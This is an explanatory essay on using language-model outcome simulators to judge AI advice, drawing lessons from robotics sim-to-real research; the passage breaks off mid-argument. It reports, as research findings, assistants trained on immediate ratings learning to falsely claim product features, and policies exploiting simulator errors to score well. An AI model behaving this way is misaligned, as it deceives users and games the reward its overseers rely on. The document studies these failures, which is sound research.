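# Sim-to-real lessons from robotics for language-model simulators that judge advice

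## Language models that simulate what advice leads to

A language model can describe what would probably happen if a person followed a given piece of advice. Some researchers use this ability to judge AI assistants. After an assistant gives advice, a second model, called an outcome simulator, describes the consequences. The advice is scored on those consequences rather than on how well it reads. Developers can use the scores to compare finished assistants or as the reward in training a new one.

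The idea responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training assistants to do what people want. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to give more answers like the preferred ones. People make these choices when the conversation ends, before anyone has acted on the advice.

A tenant with seven months left on her lease has a job offer in another city and asks an assistant whether to end the lease early and move. The assistant gives a warm, detailed answer telling her to take the job, and she rates the conversation five stars. Whether the advice was good depends on what happens afterwards, including what the landlord charges for ending the lease early, how soon a new tenant moves in, what a flat costs in the other city, and whether the job lasts beyond the probation period. She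 had to guess at all of this when she rated the conversation, and she based much of her guess on what the assistant had told her.

One remedy is to follow up with the person a year later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues for follow-up beyond the session, which can help distinguish momentary relief from longer-lasting outcomes. But follow-up is slow, and its results are hard to interpret. The same paper describes a four-week study of chatbot use in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, though people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. Because the study did not randomize the amount of use, the second finding cannot show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. A developer who needs a reward for each of many thousands of conversations cannot get them through follow-up, but an outcome simulator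 can supply each one as fast as it can generate text.

Roboticists call the rule that picks a robot's actions its policy. Similarly, an assistant's policy is its way of advising, for instance whether it asks about the break clause before it mentions moving. A user simulator is a language model that plays the person talking to the assistant, and it may also rate the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants practised multi-turn conversation with user simulators. Those rewarded by the simulator itself did better than those rewarded by a separate judge model, and their training took much less computation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training against a sufficiently human-like user simulator worked better than training on single turns of real conversations, although the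 users in that comparison were simulators too.

A user simulator models the conversation, and an outcome simulator models what happens after it. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a test of how well user simulators stand in for people, makes a related distinction between interaction quality (how the conversation feels) and outcome quality (how well the assistant completes the user's task). In that test, a rater can inspect the outcome as soon as the session ends because it is something like a finished document, whereas the tenant's outcome is months away.

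### Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a full training method on this basis, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Hindsight simulation means showing evaluators the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it.

In one round of their online shop, a user simulator plays a customer whose instructions require a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three televisions, and only its chatbot has the full specifications, so the customer has to ask. After the conversation, the user simulator writes out its reasoning and picks television A, B, C or none. The outcome simulator then produces the result of that choice, for example that the television does not have 8K after all. The evaluator gives its verdict only after this step, based on both the conversation and the outcome. It compares two shops whose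 chatbots gave different answers and picks the one whose service it judges more satisfactory. Each comparison gives a preference pair, and these pairs are the training data.

Liang and colleagues used the pairs to train the assistant in two ways. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), they first fitted a reward model to predict the evaluator's preferences, then had the assistant generate new answers and trained it on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the stored pairs without a reward model.

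The same loop would work for the tenant's case. A user simulator plays her, talks to the assistant and decides to give notice. An outcome simulator then describes what happens over the following year. The evaluator reads about the exit fee and the new job before rating the advice.

Why should it matter that the rating comes last? The paper's argument starts from a definition of utility. If the conversation ends at time k, the user's utility is a sum over the next N steps:

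U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), for t from k to k + N

In this sum, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can observe the sum when the conversation ends, so ordinary feedback uses the *foresight value* instead, which is the utility a person expects given their beliefs at that moment. Because the conversation has shaped those beliefs, an assistant can raise the foresight value without improving the tenant's outcome, by telling the tenant that landlords seldom insist on exit fees. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once people (or training algorithms) optimize the measure.

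The *hindsight value* is the same expectation taken under the simulator's beliefs. The experimenter can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the simulator predicts outcomes from the decision alone. The assistant can still influence the decision, as advice is meant to, but its words can no longer make the predicted outcomes look better. Liang and colleagues say this works even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own inaccurate model of the world.

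They also prove a bound on the error from stopping the simulation after N steps. If a developer compares two policies by their utility over those steps only, the measured difference is within γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) of the true difference, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards a single step can bring. If each of the tenant's steps is one month and γ is 0.9, the possible error after twelve months is about 2.5 times the range of one month's reward, and it takes three years to fall to about 0.2 times that range. A γ of 0.9 is already a steep monthly discount, and a more patient tenant would need a longer simulation. The bound assumes that the N simulated steps are correct.

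### What the experiments measured

The experiments cover the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing online courses. Each setting has ten categories of options (televisions and laptops, for example). Each case offers three options, each with a price and eight features. Sometimes a feature is marked "not specified" to test whether the assistant admits that it does not know. The experimenters also varied whether the user could see the prices and whether the user cared about them. For each task they collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 cases for testing.

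The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models released in 2023 and 2024. In the main experiments, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both evaluator and outcome simulator. An ablation (a rerun with one component changed) used the assistant's own model as the simulator instead. The ablation is sensible because an assistant that learns from a model roughly ten times its size may improve for reasons that have little to do with hindsight.

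Liang and colleagues scored each case by what they call true utility:

- U = 0 if the user chooses nothing;
- U = −1 if the chosen option lacks the feature the user requires;
- otherwise U = the lowest price among the options that have the feature, divided by the price the user paid.

A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 gets a "true utility" of 0.8. The experimenters calculate this score from an attribute table they wrote. The score is exact within the shop, but it covers only a very small part of what can go well or badly after a person takes advice, and no such table exists for the tenant.

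Training on immediate ratings steadily raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered their true utility. With Llama-2-7B and PPO, satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 ended at 0.97 and true utility at −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none did, and the customer bought nothing. Hindsight training raised average true utility to 0.18 while satisfaction stayed high. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses. The gap between satisfaction and utility was wider under PPO than under DPO, which fits the diagnosis because PPO keeps trying new answers against the reward model and so has more chances to find one that pleases and misleads.

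Those results involved only language models, so Liang and colleagues tested whether they held for people. They recruited 200 participants online and spread them over ten shopping scenarios, half with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The chatbot's answers were written in advance. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

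| Mean result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Most developers would have only the data in the first row, which hardly differ between the two assistants. The other rows show clear differences, with p-values of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or smaller for the comparisons of later ratings, utility and regret. The early rating correlated with true utility only among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant.

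This is good evidence that an assistant trained on simulated customers can serve real ones better when they are shopping with a requirement the experimenters assigned. It is weaker evidence about simulated outcomes. After deciding, participants learned a fact from the attribute table, so no simulator had to predict how a purchase would turn out over time. In a separate check of the user simulator, using ten further scenarios with 30 participants each, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority of people every time, and its purchase decisions matched theirs with 95% accuracy. An equivalent check of the tenant's outcome simulator would require following a group of tenants for some years.

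In one failure from the paper, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wanted the cheapest. Dishwashers A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, while C's entry for racks was "not specified". The hindsight-trained assistant wrongly told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, it had adjustable racks, and the outcome gave the evaluator no reason to object. The purchase still scores 0.81 by the formula. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to "partial hindsight", meaning that the evaluator learns about the chosen product but not the others. In the laboratory, they remedy this with oracle hindsight, which reveals the full set of outcome information. The failure matters more for the tenant than for the shop, because a tenant who moves never finds out how staying would have gone and so has only partial hindsight.

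### Where the method stands

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop and published it in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026. The abstract of the published version (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same three settings and adds tests on general benchmarks of truthfulness, hallucination and trustworthiness. On those benchmarks, the hindsight-trained models did better than those trained on immediate ratings, even though the training covered only one task.

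Later work has supported the account of the problem more than the proposed solution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to their truth. Its tests, which include 2,400 scenarios spanning 100 AI assistants, show that RLHF makes models markedly more likely to make such statements.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies outcome simulation to society at large rather than to shopping. Its simulator reads a question and an assistant's answer and lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with its likelihood, severity and timescale (days, months or years). A model then identifies the groups the worst events would affect and writes feedback from each group's point of view, which the assistant uses to revise its answer. The revised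 answers can also serve as the preferred examples in DPO training. This kind of simulation is much closer to the tenant's case than one about choosing from a table of televisions.

It also lacks the shop's table and the shop's separation between the assistant's words and the simulator. Sun and colleagues report an improvement of over 20% on 100 prompts with non-obvious harms. With the open model Vicuna, their revised answers beat those of rival methods in 92 to 95% of cases on one safety benchmark and in 52 to 61% on another. These wins measure how one answer compared with another, not whether the projected events would have happened. The shop's simulator could work from the decision alone, but here the simulator reads the whole answer, so it might give a milder forecast just because the answer sounds prudent. For the tenant, a designer could restore the separation by passing on only what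 she did ("gave notice on 1 March") and the facts of her lease.

### Why robotics is a natural comparison

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error needs a very large number of trials. On a physical floor, it does them one at a time and in real time, and when it falls somebody has to pick it up and perhaps replace a gearbox. Roboticists therefore turned to physics simulators, which compute the same movements from equations in small time steps. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and a simulated fall damages nothing. Every trial can also start from exactly the same position, so roboticists can compare two policies on the same test.

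Each of these advantages has a counterpart in advice. A simulated tenant can lose her deposit a thousand times in an afternoon without harm to anyone, and two assistants can advise the same tenant on the same day of the same lease. In both fields, however, training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works nowhere else. A robot that runs well on simulated ground may fall over on carpet. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated world and the real one the reality gap, and they call the use of a simulator-trained policy in the real world sim-to-real transfer. They have spent three decades learning which policies still work after transfer. Throughout that time, they could run a policy on a real robot as often as they liked and measure how far it walked.

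## The reality gap and its parts

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sim-to-real research, defines two separate quantities. The reality gap is how much the simulated world differs from the real one, and the performance gap is how much performance a robot loses when it moves from simulation to the real world.

### Formal definitions

The definitions rest on a standard model of a machine that acts on incomplete information. At each moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state s, which includes the angles of its joints, the friction of the floor and the charge in its battery. The robot cannot read s directly. Its sensors return an observation, such as a camera image, and from the observations so far the policy picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state. Two rules describe such a world. The transition model T gives the probability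 of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The observation model O gives the probability of each possible sensor reading, given the state. A simulator has its own version of both rules, and the reality gap consists mainly of the differences:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ], for s and a drawn from the real world

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ], for s drawn from the real world

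G_dyn is the dynamics gap and G_perc is the perception gap. The single bar means "given". The dot stands for every possible next state or reading, so each formula compares whole distributions rather than single predictions. D measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The survey does not specify which measure to use. E is the average over the situations that arise in reality.

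Suppose the tenant has given notice. The simulator's estimate of the chance that the landlord finds a new tenant within a month is 70%, but the real chance is 40%. One common choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For this step, D is 0.3. Measures of this family are already used for language models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) applies divergence-based metrics to conversations with real people and with user simulators.

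Because the averages are taken over real situations, errors in situations that never arise don't affect them. That is reasonable for describing a simulator, but it can hide problems in training. A policy trained in simulation may steer towards unusual situations where the simulator errs in its favour, and such errors barely affect an average over real situations. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform very well in simulation simply by exploiting these inaccuracies.

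The performance gap concerns one policy, written π:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over all steps t of a trial

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

R is the reward at each step, and γ discounts later rewards, as it did in the tenant's utility. J is the policy's average total discounted reward, in the simulator or in reality. The bars in the second line mean the absolute value, so a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a performance gap. If an assistant's advice is worth 0.8 on average to simulated tenants and 0.5 to real ones, its performance gap is 0.3. Another assistant in the same simulator could have a gap of zero, just as a bad model of carpet doesn't affect a robot that stays on hard floors.

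Aljalbout and colleagues aim to minimize the performance gap, since no simulator reproduces reality exactly and transfer can succeed without an exact match. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) also reports a workshop debate on whether sim-to-real is its own field, in which both sides agreed that there will always be a reality gap.

These formulas do not measure errors in the reward. G_dyn and G_perc compare only transitions and observations, and J uses the same R in both worlds. A simulator that moved every object correctly but rewarded the wrong result would score a perfect zero on all three.

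### Where robot simulators go wrong

Contact causes much of the trouble in dynamics. When a gripper closes on a cup, the surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate. To run fast, simulators simplify this, for example by modeling contact at single points, and a policy trained in them may let the cup slip. Batteries also cause failures. A motor's torque depends on its voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this, so a robot that accelerates hard in simulation may lack the torque to do so in reality. Air turbulence is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start produces a very different flow, and a drone policy that fits its simulated flights too closely can fail unpredictably. Robots also wear out, and one that worked well when new may begin to vibrate as its joints loosen and its materials weaken.

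In each of those cases the simulator omits or simplifies a mechanism. It can also model the mechanism correctly but use the wrong value for mass or friction, so the robot's arm overshoots. Even with the right values, a simulator that advances in discrete time steps makes a small error at each step, and these errors add up over a long task.

The perception gap arises because many simulators idealize sensors. A real depth camera may return nothing from a shiny surface. Real sensor noise also changes with light, temperature and motion, while many simulators add random noise of a fixed size everywhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a typical symptom in which the robot carries out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong moment.

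Aljalbout and colleagues treat actuation, the step from command to movement, as another source of the reality gap. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque immediately, but real motors lag, and the manufacturer's firmware often applies filters and limits that the robot's owner cannot inspect. The resulting movements are late or jerky.

System design covers the setup around the robot. In the laboratory, engineers may add a virtual wall, a software limit that keeps the robot out of some region. Few add one in the simulator, where nothing can get hurt, and a policy trained without the wall may not react sensibly to it.

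*Physical AI* also names the error that the formulas leave out, the *objective gap*, which arises when success in simulation is not success in reality. For example, a simulator might count a robot's attempt to insert a part into a fixture as a success once the part reaches the right depth. The robot can then learn to reach that depth with a part that would not hold in a real fixture. This can happen even if the simulated physics is flawless, because the fault is in the rule that defines success.

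The monograph gives a way to find each gap. For the dynamics gap, engineers send identical commands to the simulator and the robot and compare the responses. For the perception gap, they compare real and simulated sensor readings of matched states. For the objective gap, they check the simulator's successes against physical results.

### The same errors in an outcome simulator

An outcome simulator starts from some facts about the person, predicts what she does and how the world responds, and writes an account. An evaluator then judges the account. Errors can enter at each stage.

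| Error | Example for the tenant | Nearest source in robotics | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing starting facts | The simulator assumes a break clause that her lease lacks | Wrong parameters | Close |
| Wrong prediction of what she does | Simulated, she gives notice at once; in life, she waits for a signed contract | Actuation, or simulated people | Forced for actuation, close for simulated people |
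| Wrong prediction of how the world responds | The flat stands empty for three months, not two weeks | Dynamics | Close in form |
| Misleading account of the result | The text dwells on the new job and omits a month of double rent | Perception | Forced |
| Wrong judgement of the result | The evaluator counts only her higher salary | Objective gap | Close |

If the simulator assumes an exit fee of one month's rent when the real fee is two, the error is much like a wrong friction coefficient, because both are definite quantities that somebody could look up or measure. But a physics engine keeps the coefficient in a file where an engineer can find it, whereas a language model can make up the fee in the middle of a sentence without flagging it. Designers can ask the model to record such guesses. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) prompts a simulator of software environments to produce plausible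 content where the real system would reveal something the simulator cannot know, and to note that this content is uncertain. The same instruction would suit the tenant's simulator, because a developer could then see that the forecast rests on a guess about the lease.

The starting facts can also be wrong across a whole set of cases. *Physical AI* uses the term "distribution gap" for when training does not cover the objects, tasks and starting positions the robot actually meets. If every simulated tenant rents alone on a standard lease, the assistant gets no practice with a tenant who shares a lease with a former partner, however well the simulator handles each case it is given.

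### Predicting what people do

The assistant cannot give notice itself, so its advice has an effect only through the tenant. Her role is therefore like that of a robot's motors, and her delays are somewhat like motor lag. The comparison is limited, however, because an engineer can measure a motor's lag on a bench, while the tenant may ignore the advice because she knows something the assistant does not. In that case, her decision not to follow it is not a defect.

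Robots that work around people offer a much better comparison, since their designers have to simulate the people as well. Aljalbout and colleagues say designers usually use simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions, and warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions in the simulation. Panellists at the 2020 workshop thought the simulators of the day could not simulate human interaction. *HRIBench* (2026), a simulated test of human-robot collaboration, uses far more elaborate human figures but still lists the variability and ambiguity of real human behaviour as a limitation.

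*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of models of people in robot training: open-loop models, in which the simulated person's actions do not depend on what the robot does, and interactive models, in which the person adapts. The distinction applies directly to advice. A simulated tenant who gives notice on 1 March whatever the assistant tells her is open-loop. She would be useless for scoring advice by its consequences, since good and bad advice would lead to the same outcome.

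An interactive model needs data on how people respond to the machine, and *i-Sim2Real* (2022) describes a circular problem in getting it. Researchers need a robot that can already interact with people to record useful interactions, but they need a model of the people to train that robot in simulation. The paper's method starts with a rough human model built from a little real data. Researchers train a policy against the model, record real people interacting with the resulting robot, and use the recordings to improve the model before training again. An assistant's developer has the same problem, because records of tenants who decided alone are weak evidence of what tenants do after a persuasive conversation. Each round is far slower for the assistant, because a robot session yields its data the same day, while a tenant may take weeks to decide.

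Researchers who study user simulators have borrowed the roboticists' term. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, divide the gap in two. The *behavioural gap* covers simulated users' conversational style, how much information they give per turn, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react to the assistant's mistakes. The *evaluative gap* covers how automatic verdicts on the assistant differ from people's own. They found a substantial gap of both kinds. However, their behavioural measures cover only the conversation, so a simulator could reproduce the tenant's hesitations and spelling perfectly and still be wrong about whether she posts the letter.

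### Predicting how the world responds

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys "text world models", which take a state and an action and return the next state as text. It treats the environment and the user as separate things to model. For the environment, the definition of the dynamics gap carries over almost unchanged. A simulator gives a distribution over what the landlord does next, and there is presumably a real distribution too.

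Several of the roboticists' sources of the reality gap also have counterparts in simulators that judge advice. The tenant's savings are like a robot's battery. In one month she may have to pay the exit fee, a new deposit and a removal firm, and a simulator that does not track her balance will show her paying for all three even if she can't afford them. Whether she keeps her job after probation may depend on small accidents, as turbulence depends on small disturbances. Changes in rents and tenancy law after the model's training ends are like wear on a robot, because in both cases the simulator represents the system as it was at an earlier date. Physical contact has no counterpart that I would trust a designer to use, beyond the general point that fast approximations fail where interactions are complicated.

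Small errors also accumulate over simulated months, as they do over a physics engine's time steps. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models as simulators of software tools, describes a failure called state drift, in which a model without persistent memory silently loses earlier changes. The tenant's simulator, for example, might have her forfeit her deposit in April and spend that money in September.

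The match is looser than the formula suggests for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues observe that correctness in text worlds is "subjective and semantic" and that there is rarely a single right next state. T is a distribution, so it can already represent many possible next states. But "the landlord kept the deposit" and "she never got her deposit back" may describe the same event, so D has to compare meanings, and a person or model has to decide which sentences mean the same. Second, a physics engine applies the same equations wherever it is used, while a language model's forecast can change with the wording of the question, so two descriptions of the same lease may lead to different forecasts of the year.

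Part of the tenant's world follows exact rules. Li and colleagues note that where a domain has precise rules, a designer can have a program apply them instead of having a model freely predict the outcome. Ordinary code can compute the exit fee from the lease and a date, while the language model still has to predict the landlord's mood and the employer's plans.

### A description with no state beneath it

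The perception gap is the hardest part of the robotic scheme to transfer. Its formula measures how sensor readings differ for a given state s, which requires a state that exists apart from the readings. A robot simulator stores the cup's position as numbers and then renders an image from them, so an engineer can keep the position fixed and compare the image with a photograph. In an outcome simulator that writes free text, the description is the only state. If the account does not mention the double rent, no stored bank balance shows that the tenant paid it, so omitting the rent from the account is the same error as making a false prediction about her money.

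Text-based environments do not have to work this way. *From Word to World* (2025) points out that their true state usually contains more than the agent reads, as in a text game whose program tracks objects the player has not found. Liu and colleagues used software of this kind to separate the two errors. In each of 400 test cases, they gave a language model the stored state of a tool (a fund-management system, for example), a command and the code that carries it out. The model had to predict both the message the tool would return and the changes to its stored state. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions.

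Models often predicted the right message but the wrong state. In the 300 cases where the command changed something, GPT-5.4 predicted the message exactly 75.7% of the time and the new state 22.7% of the time. In harder cases, with three or more changes, four of the seven models still got the message exactly right in 50 to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The state score was strict, since it required an exact match and some fields held clock times that no model could predict without running the code. The main results also come from models with extended reasoning switched off. Even so, anyone who read only the messages would have missed many of the errors. Liu and colleagues could catch them because a program held the true state, but nobody has such a program for the tenant's year.

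A designer can restore part of the separation. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* keeps a structured record of the session, decides how each action changes that record, and submits the observation text along with those changes. Li and colleagues describe a similar remedy that uses a database to support each simulated environment. The tenant's simulator could keep a ledger of her balance, notice date, rent and employment status, and write its account from that ledger. A checker could then find an account that leaves out the double rent. The ledger would still be a prediction, and it would work better for money and dates than for whether she is lonely in the new city.

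The two settings also differ in who a wrong description misleads. A robot's policy acts on its sensor readings, so a perception error sends the robot to the wrong place. In hindsight simulation, the evaluator reads the account after the assistant has finished advising, so a misleading account corrupts the score.

### Judging the result

The objective gap transfers to simulators that judge advice with little change. The evaluator's definition of a good year corresponds to the rule that credits an insertion by its depth. If that definition is salary minus costs, an assistant can get high scores by sending tenants to well-paid jobs in cities where they know nobody, even if the simulator predicts every detail of their year correctly.

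Zhou and colleagues give an example from customer service, where the stakes are lower and the objective is simpler. In the benchmark they studied, an automatic check compares the final state of a database with an expected result. This check can reject a valid alternative solution, and it gives the same label to completing a task and to correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids. If rules are unreliable for flight changes and returned parcels, a rule for judging the tenant's year is likely to be worse.

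Simulator errors are easier to correct in robotics because the outcomes are easier to check. An engineer who doubts the simulator's result for an insertion can pull on the part, and other engineers will agree about whether it held. To check a simulator's judgment of advice to the tenant, a developer would first have to decide whose standard to use and when to apply it. She may regret the move in the first month, feel glad of it by the sixth, and never agree with an evaluator who looks only at her bank balance.

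## How accurate a simulator has to be

Every outcome simulator will have some of the errors in the previous section, so a developer has to decide which ones matter. Roboticists have some evidence on this. Under the heading "Wrong Models, Better Controllers", Aljalbout and colleagues cite two studies in which a controller did better with a model that was accurate in only a few places, or that had the wrong physical values. In both studies, the controller uses the model to predict where many possible sequences of actions would lead, carries out the first action of the most promising one, and then plans again.

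### What the robot studies found

Engineers usually train a model of a robot's movements for likelihood, which means the model learns to assign high probability to recorded movements, regardless of the robot's task. The controller, however, uses the model to collect as much reward as possible. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with higher likelihood lead to more reward. They trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running figure called the half cheetah. Controllers tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole range of possible states.

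They also made a good model worse on purpose. With one of the cart models, the controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The controller's plans looked much the same except at one point in the run. An outcome simulator could fail in the same way if it predicted the tenant's rent, commute and bills correctly for a year but was wrong about the week her probation ends.

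As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training errors more weight the closer they were to the expert's path. This helped when there was little training data. With more data, results became more variable, and models trained too close to the expert's path did worse because the controller's random variations took it into states the model had little training on. The study's finding is therefore narrower than the survey's summary of it, which is that accuracy near high-return behaviour beats uniform accuracy. The method also requires knowing the expert's path in advance. In the tenant's case, developers would have to know the best advice before building the simulator meant to identify it.

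Lambert and colleagues expected that concentrating instead on high-reward outcomes, which are easier to recognize, would fail because the model would be accurate near the goal but poor on the steps that lead there. A simulator built mostly from accounts of people happily settled in new cities would have this fault if it had little data on how they got out of their leases.

Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2022), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Robust Model Predictive Control under Model Parameter Uncertainty*, tuned a robot's model for reward rather than physical accuracy. Their method picks a range of values for a quantity such as mass, along with settings for the controller, runs the robot, and uses the reward to decide what to try next. For the half cheetah, the tuned range of masses earned a reward of 701.29, more than the true mass did. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, they found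 that a model with too much damping (resistance to movement) could also do better than the correct one. The controller pushed harder to overcome resistance that wasn't there, so the arm moved faster, although its movements became uncertain near the target. The wrong value made up for a weakness in that controller, and another controller might need a different value.

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude from this study that tuning parameters for performance works better than planning with the most likely ones. But the tuning requires rewards measured on the system the robot will use. In a test on a physical arm, Guzman and colleagues ran 50 rounds of eight trials, and the estimated arm lengths ended up close to the true ones. In the tenant's case, the equivalent would be following 400 people for a year each to tune a simulator for one assistant. Robotics therefore offers good evidence that a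 useful model can be wrong, but its method for finding the useful errors requires the real outcomes that an outcome simulator is supposed to replace.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it. According to Li and colleagues, researchers who build text world models increasingly judge a model by its usefulness to an agent rather than by whether its words match the real output.

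### When simulated outcomes rank advice correctly

If a developer uses an outcome simulator only to choose between pieces of advice, its scores need to put the better advice first. Let U(A) be the real value of following advice A, S(A) its simulated value and e(A) the error, so that S(A) = U(A) + e(A). Suppose A is really better than B. The simulator ranks them correctly when S(A) is greater than S(B), which rearranges to:

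e(B) − e(A) < U(A) − U(B)

If option A is better than option B, a simulator can misjudge both by any amount and still rank A higher, as long as it does not overrate B relative to A by as much as A's real advantage.

Suppose advice A, to wait for a signed contract before giving notice, has a real value of 0.6, and advice B, to give notice today, has a real value of 0.5. Two simulators score them as follows.

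| Advice | Real value | Error, simulator 1 | Score, simulator 1 | Error, simulator 2 | Score, simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for the contract | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B: give notice today | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Simulator 2 has half the average error of simulator 1, but it recommends the worse advice. Simulator 1 might overestimate how much the tenant will like the new city. Since she ends up there either way, that error cancels when the two pieces of advice are compared. Simulator 2 might be right about the city but leave out the chance that the employer withdraws the offer, which hurts her only if she has already given notice.

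Accuracy still helps. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the simulator is certain to rank two pieces of advice correctly when their real values differ by more than 2ε. The same reasoning limits the damage when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many candidates:

U(best) − U(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best) ≤ 2ε

Misranking two pieces of advice that are nearly equally good does little harm. The danger is that the simulator will greatly overrate some bad advice, and a training run that tries many kinds of advice is likely to find it, much as robot controllers have exploited flaws in physics engines.

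More comparisons do not remove this kind of error. In their theoretical analysis, Liang and colleagues assume an evaluator who usually, but not always, prefers the better outcome. With simulator error included, the probability that this evaluator prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = σ( β · [ U(A) − U(B) + e(A) − e(B) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the evaluator distinguishes between outcomes. If β is 10, the evaluator picks A 73% of the time with simulator 1 and 27% of the time with simulator 2. Errors that vary randomly from one simulated year to the next tend to average out over thousands of pairs. If the simulator's error always favours giving notice today, adding more pairs won't remove it and will make the assistant more confident in the wrong lesson.

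e(A) − e(B) is the error in the predicted effect of choosing course A over course B. A model can be good at predicting how tenants usually fare and still be bad at predicting this effect. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models in game worlds with many agents, where the game engine can supply the true result of an intervention. It describes the models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". Their estimates of effects were poorly calibrated, and their forecasting accuracy alone did not explain how useful their advice was. Games differ greatly from tenancies, but if the same pattern holds for tenancies, language models are better at the part of the forecast that cancels out than at the part that decides the ranking.

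Equal errors also cancel only when every option has them. In the shop, buying nothing has a true utility of 0. If a simulator overrated every purchase by 0.2 but correctly scored buying nothing at 0, a purchase worth −0.1 would score 0.1 and look better than buying nothing. A developer who simulates the move but gives staying in the flat a fixed value runs the same risk.

Some decisions depend on a probability rather than a ranking, such as a rule to advise against moving if the tenant's chance of losing the new job exceeds 20%. A developer who cared only about ranking might train the simulator on pairwise comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) shows how this can make probabilities less accurate. Its language model predicted the results of a robot's push and initially estimated the probability of a hazard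 with an error of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occur under the given conditions. The robot pushes only when the predicted hazard probability is below a fixed threshold, so it began to avoid safe pushes. Further training on outcomes instead of comparisons moved at most 1.4 points. The paper presents this as proof that the distortion can happen and leaves open how common it is.

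### The argument from independence

Liang and colleagues have another reason for tolerating an inaccurate simulator. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A designer can keep the conversation out of the outcome simulator's prompt.
2. The simulator's errors are then independent of what the assistant said.
3. The assistant therefore gains nothing by trying to distort the simulated outcomes.

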